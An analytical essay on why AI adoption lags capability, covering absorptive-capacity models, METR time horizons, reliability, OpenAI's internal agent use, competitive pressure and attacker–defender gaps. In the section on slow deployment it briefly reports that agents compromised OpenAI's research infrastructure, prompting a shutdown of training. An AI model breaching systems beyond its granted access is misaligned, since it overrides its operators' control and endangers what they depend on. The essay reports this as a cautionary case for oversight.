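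Both versions probably describe some uses of AI. A firm that has never used a frontier model can rent the newest one tomorrow and use it to draft letters, because the vendor has already done nearly all the work needed to catch up. But a bank that wants to use an agent in trade accounting needs a log of the agent's mistakes, a separate identity for it and test cases, and a bank without these cannot make up for them by buying a better model. As new agents become able to do longer tasks alone, such a bank lacks more of the groundwork it needs to use them.

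### A frontier without a unit

Using either model requires a definition of what it means for capability to double, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can give one. Measuring how fast AI improves requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is for temperature, and measuring doubling also requires a true zero. A model that scores 20 per cent on a benchmark is not twice as capable as one that scores 10 per cent.

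The zero and unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. The size of the gap between two scores depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes between a model's ability and its benchmark scores, and other curves would fit about as well.

Time horizons look more promising because they are measured in hours. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. But the same proportional increase in time horizon does not always represent the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI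 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Treating hours themselves as the unit also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Lewis points out that, measured this way, the step between them was larger than all previous AI progress.

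Whether capability outruns use can depend on the scale chosen. If capability rises by 10 points a year on some index instead of doubling, a Nelson–Phelps follower with c at 0.35 ends up about 29 points behind (10 ÷ 0.35) and stays there, so the ratio between the two scores approaches one. Lewis considers the steady line of Epoch AI's index and the steep curve of METR's horizons to be essentially the same trend plotted on different scales.

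Comparing dates avoids part of this problem. If an insurer's agent starts settling windscreen claims this year, and models could already do that work reliably two years ago, the insurer is two years behind on any scale. Checking this would require running old models on the insurer's own claims, and the answer would differ from task to task. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as "jagged", meaning they reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. It recommends measuring that unevenness directly.

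### Four views of how fast AI will spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect use to lag behind capability because most of the obstacles lie outside the models. They call their view "AI as normal technology", meaning that people should treat AI like electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain from better models to effects on society, and argue that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it.

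Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide that chain into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Each has its own speed limit. A method that works in a demonstration may be too unreliable for a product, users need time to learn, safety concerns slow progress further, and organisations and laws have to change. Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

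Better models would not remove these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They conclude that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough is a reason to accept or reject their view. This is consistent, but it means only evidence about adoption can count against them.

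OpenAI describes much the same gap as a "capability overhang", the difference between what available models can do and what users get from them. According to AI CERTs' *OpenAI's Capability Overhang*, OpenAI executives warned in January 2026 that the overhang was growing, and the company reported that power users consume seven times as much computing as typical users. AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, also presents this as a sevenfold difference in productivity. That doesn't follow, because heavy users may be repeating queries after bad answers rather than doing more useful work.

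The term suggests that there is unused value which the right work could release, and OpenAI sells that work through its deployment company. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that developers have begun to help customers with early adoption, citing OpenAI engineers' work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers. The disagreement is over how much engineers can do. They can connect a model to a farm's records in weeks, but they cannot change a law or persuade two departments to merge their procedures.

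Others expect AI to spread quickly, though not instantly. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion and puts great weight on AI that improves itself. The case for fast diffusion is partly that AI arrives over the internet, so customers need no new wiring or machines, and partly that it removes some of its own obstacles by writing the code that connects it to old systems. In the Nelson–Phelps model, this means c rises along with T. If the frontier doubles every six months, a fourfold rise in c to 1.4 would let a follower settle at half the frontier's level instead of a fifth.

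Steps that AI cannot speed up, such as approvals and retraining, limit how far c can rise. If these steps take up half of a year-long project, the project will still take at least six months, however fast AI writes the software. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that self-improving AI cannot overcome external bottlenecks by improving its own design.

The remaining view is that organisations have less to catch up with than benchmarks suggest, because models are not reliable enough for much of the work. On this view, a firm that keeps an agent out of production may be making full use of what the agent can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam converts models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR time horizons and compares these estimates with records from inside AI companies. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates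 are 33 times as long as the tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

### How fast the frontier moves

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

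The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

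Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already seemed much too conservative by early March, after the result for Opus 4.6. That result had a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. METR's newer figure of 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the January forecast was right.

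Progress is weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems that a program can mark, but much of the work in organisations is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

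None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow for rapid progress in capability. Adoption figures are a fairer test of their view, and they are mixed. The share of American businesses that use AI rose by less than half in the year to November 2026, while output from ChatGPT Enterprise grew sevenfold in nine months. In his slides, Narayanan contrasts a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI has reached many people quickly but taken over much less of their work, which could be part of either a process that lasts decades or one that is just beginning to speed up.

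### How much reliability costs

A 50 per cent time horizon says little about work that an organisation would leave unsupervised. A simple assumption gives an idea of the difference. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and h is its 50 per cent horizon, then:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

| Success rate the user needs | Longest suitable task if h is 27 hours |
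|---|---|
| 10% | 90 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

An organisation that needs 99 per cent reliability can use this agent only for tasks of up to about 23 minutes, roughly a seventieth of the published horizon. The table assumes a constant failure rate, which real agents don't have, and METR's software tasks may be harder than paying an invoice. It therefore shows only how steeply usable capability can fall as the required reliability rises.

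Under the same formula, the reliability argument can hold only for a limited time, because every figure in the table doubles when h doubles. If h doubles every 3.6 months, the organisation that needs 99 per cent reliability would go from 23-minute tasks to tasks of nearly four hours within a year. If unreliability is what holds it back today, it could soon have much more usable capability to absorb.

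Naam's factor of 33 is about five doublings, so work inside OpenAI would be about 18 months behind the estimates if both grew at METR's rate. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the lag was getting longer. Part of the difference may be due to researchers handing over harder tasks as agents improve, which keeps the measured success rate down.

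### A company that knows its own models

OpenAI's research staff should have about as much absorptive capacity for frontier models as anyone. They build the models and the harness, and they can change either when something doesn't work. Their work is also mostly coding and running experiments, the kind of work agents do best. If agents still often fail there, it is unlikely to be because the staff lack expertise.

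OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports how often agents completed delegated tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between August and mid-October, success without help ranged from 25 per cent for writing the code that runs and serves models to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems.

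A threefold difference within one research organisation suggests that the type of task limits agents at least as much as their users' skill does. This supports the view that unreliability explains part of the gap. But the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which permanent unreliability cannot explain. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to choose suitable tasks, some of the improvement came from greater absorptive capacity rather than better models.

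AI use grew very fast. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day in October. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When 101 people were asked a hypothetical question, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. An ordinary firm would have to pay list prices, so it could not copy this, but the figures show how much AI people can use when they aren't limited by money or permission.

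People still had to do much of the work around the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for a tiny share of the agents' output. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". Checking 5.7 agent-days of work would take a researcher 3.8 hours, nearly half of their own day, if each hour of an agent's work needed five minutes of checking.

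Anthropic's use of AI in its own research may be speeding up progress at the frontier. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

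If METR is right, the original models leave out the effect of absorption on the frontier. Nelson and Phelps treated the frontier's growth as given, but AI developers absorb their own models first and use them to build the next ones. As they get better at using AI, g rises for everyone else. A hospital's gap could then grow, even with the same c, because researchers at an AI developer have learned to run more agents at once.

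### When slow use is safer

If risks arise at deployment, slow deployment leaves more time to address them. A firm that waits a year before letting agents make payments can learn from frauds against other firms, and a flaw in a new model affects fewer customers before somebody finds it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that safety efforts should focus on deployment, where individuals, firms and governments have many chances to intervene. They want institutions to build resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody predicted.

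Use of an AI capability can grow slowly and then jump. Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after OpenAI first released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. That did little harm in a chatbot. But if an accounting software supplier switched on a payment agent in a routine update, thousands of firms could go from using AI to draft payments to letting it send them within a week, before they had set a spending limit.

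For safety, the gap between what agents have permission to do and what the organisation can test and review matters more than the gap between capability and use, which can be wide and quite safe or narrow and dangerous. A firm that gives an old model unrestricted access to its bank account has a dangerous gap of the first kind, even though it is far behind the frontier.

Competition can widen that gap. Suppose two insurers are deciding whether to let AI agents settle claims before testing is finished. An insurer that goes first takes $2 million of business from the other, and its agents' extra mistakes cost it $1 million.

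| | Rival waits | Rival goes early |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer waits | $0 | −$2 million |
| Insurer goes early | +$1 million | −$1 million |

Each insurer does better by going early, whatever its rival does. If both go early, the business they take from each other cancels out and each loses $1 million, although neither would lose anything if both waited. If each insurer's mistakes cost it $3 million, waiting would be the better choice. But if customers bear $2 million of that in wrongly refused claims, each insurer loses only $1 million itself and still goes early. The two insurers and their customers then lose $6 million in total. A rule that makes insurers pay for wrongful refusals would give them a reason to wait again.

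Some firms resist this pressure, and many teams with agents in production have limited them to a few steps. But a firm may give in if a rival has just cut prices by 10 per cent.

Organisations with expertise can still give access too early. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the system in which models train. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI could stop because its people noticed the problem and it had the authority to halt the work. It now writes that it "cannot assume" that progress in safety will keep pace with capability. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI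 companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Restricting one model can shift use to others. In August OpenAI required its researchers to run the Astra model in more secure environments. The following week, the computing power they allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59 per cent, but increased use of other models replaced about 85 per cent of the loss. In an ordinary firm, staff who lose access to an approved agent may switch to another approved one or to an unmonitored personal account, so the firm has to know which tools they switch to as well as which they stop using.

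### Gaps between firms

The faster the frontier advances, the wider the gap between firms that absorb new technology well and firms that absorb it poorly. In the Nelson–Phelps model, if the frontier doubles every year, a firm with c = 1 uses about 1.8 times as much of it as a firm with c = 0.35. If the frontier doubles every six months, this rises to about 2.1 times, but it can never exceed the ratio of the two values of c. The logistic version has no such limit, because the weaker firm's share of the frontier can fall towards zero.

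Several things could limit the gap. Vendors can sell finished agents to firms that could not build one, and cheaper models give firms with small budgets the capabilities that were at the frontier a year ago. Firms can also raise their own c, as most countries below Benhabib and Spiegel's threshold did by expanding schooling. That took decades, though, and a small manufacturer whose competitor processes orders at half the cost may not have that long.

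Firms with middling absorptive capacity may be a greater safety worry than those that drop out, because a firm that barely uses AI exposes few people to its mistakes. The best absorbers can afford testing and review. A firm in the middle may have acquired only one part of absorptive capacity. It can connect an agent to its systems in an afternoon, because the software has become easy to use, but it has never measured an error rate.

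### Gaps between attackers and defenders

Attackers can use much less reliable agents than defenders can. A criminal who tries to break into 1,000 companies needs only one success and does not have to repair what goes wrong elsewhere. If an agent succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. By the rough formula above, an attacker who accepts a 10 per cent success rate could give a model with a 27-hour horizon tasks of up to 90 hours, while a hospital that needs 99 per cent reliability could give it tasks of only up to 23 minutes.

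Attackers also avoid most of what slows organisations down, such as needing approval from a compliance department or agreement from a union. But failed attempts can alert the target, and developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks.

Defenders also have advantages. They can inspect their own code, and developers can give them a new model before the public gets it. They can also use unreliable agents to search for flaws, since a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it. The harder part is repairing the flaws without breaking systems that thousands of people depend on. By November, maintainers of open-source software had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

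Narayanan argues against keeping AI in few hands, because it would make shocks "much more sudden when they do occur" and would concentrate power. Wide access lets more defenders practise against weaker attacks before strong ones arrive. The argument depends on defenders putting what they get to use about as fast as attackers do. If defenders receive a model 30 days before attackers, and a hospital needs 45 days to install the resulting fixes, the hospital is still exposed for 15 days. Cutting its installation time to 30 days would remove that exposure, as would a 45-day head start.
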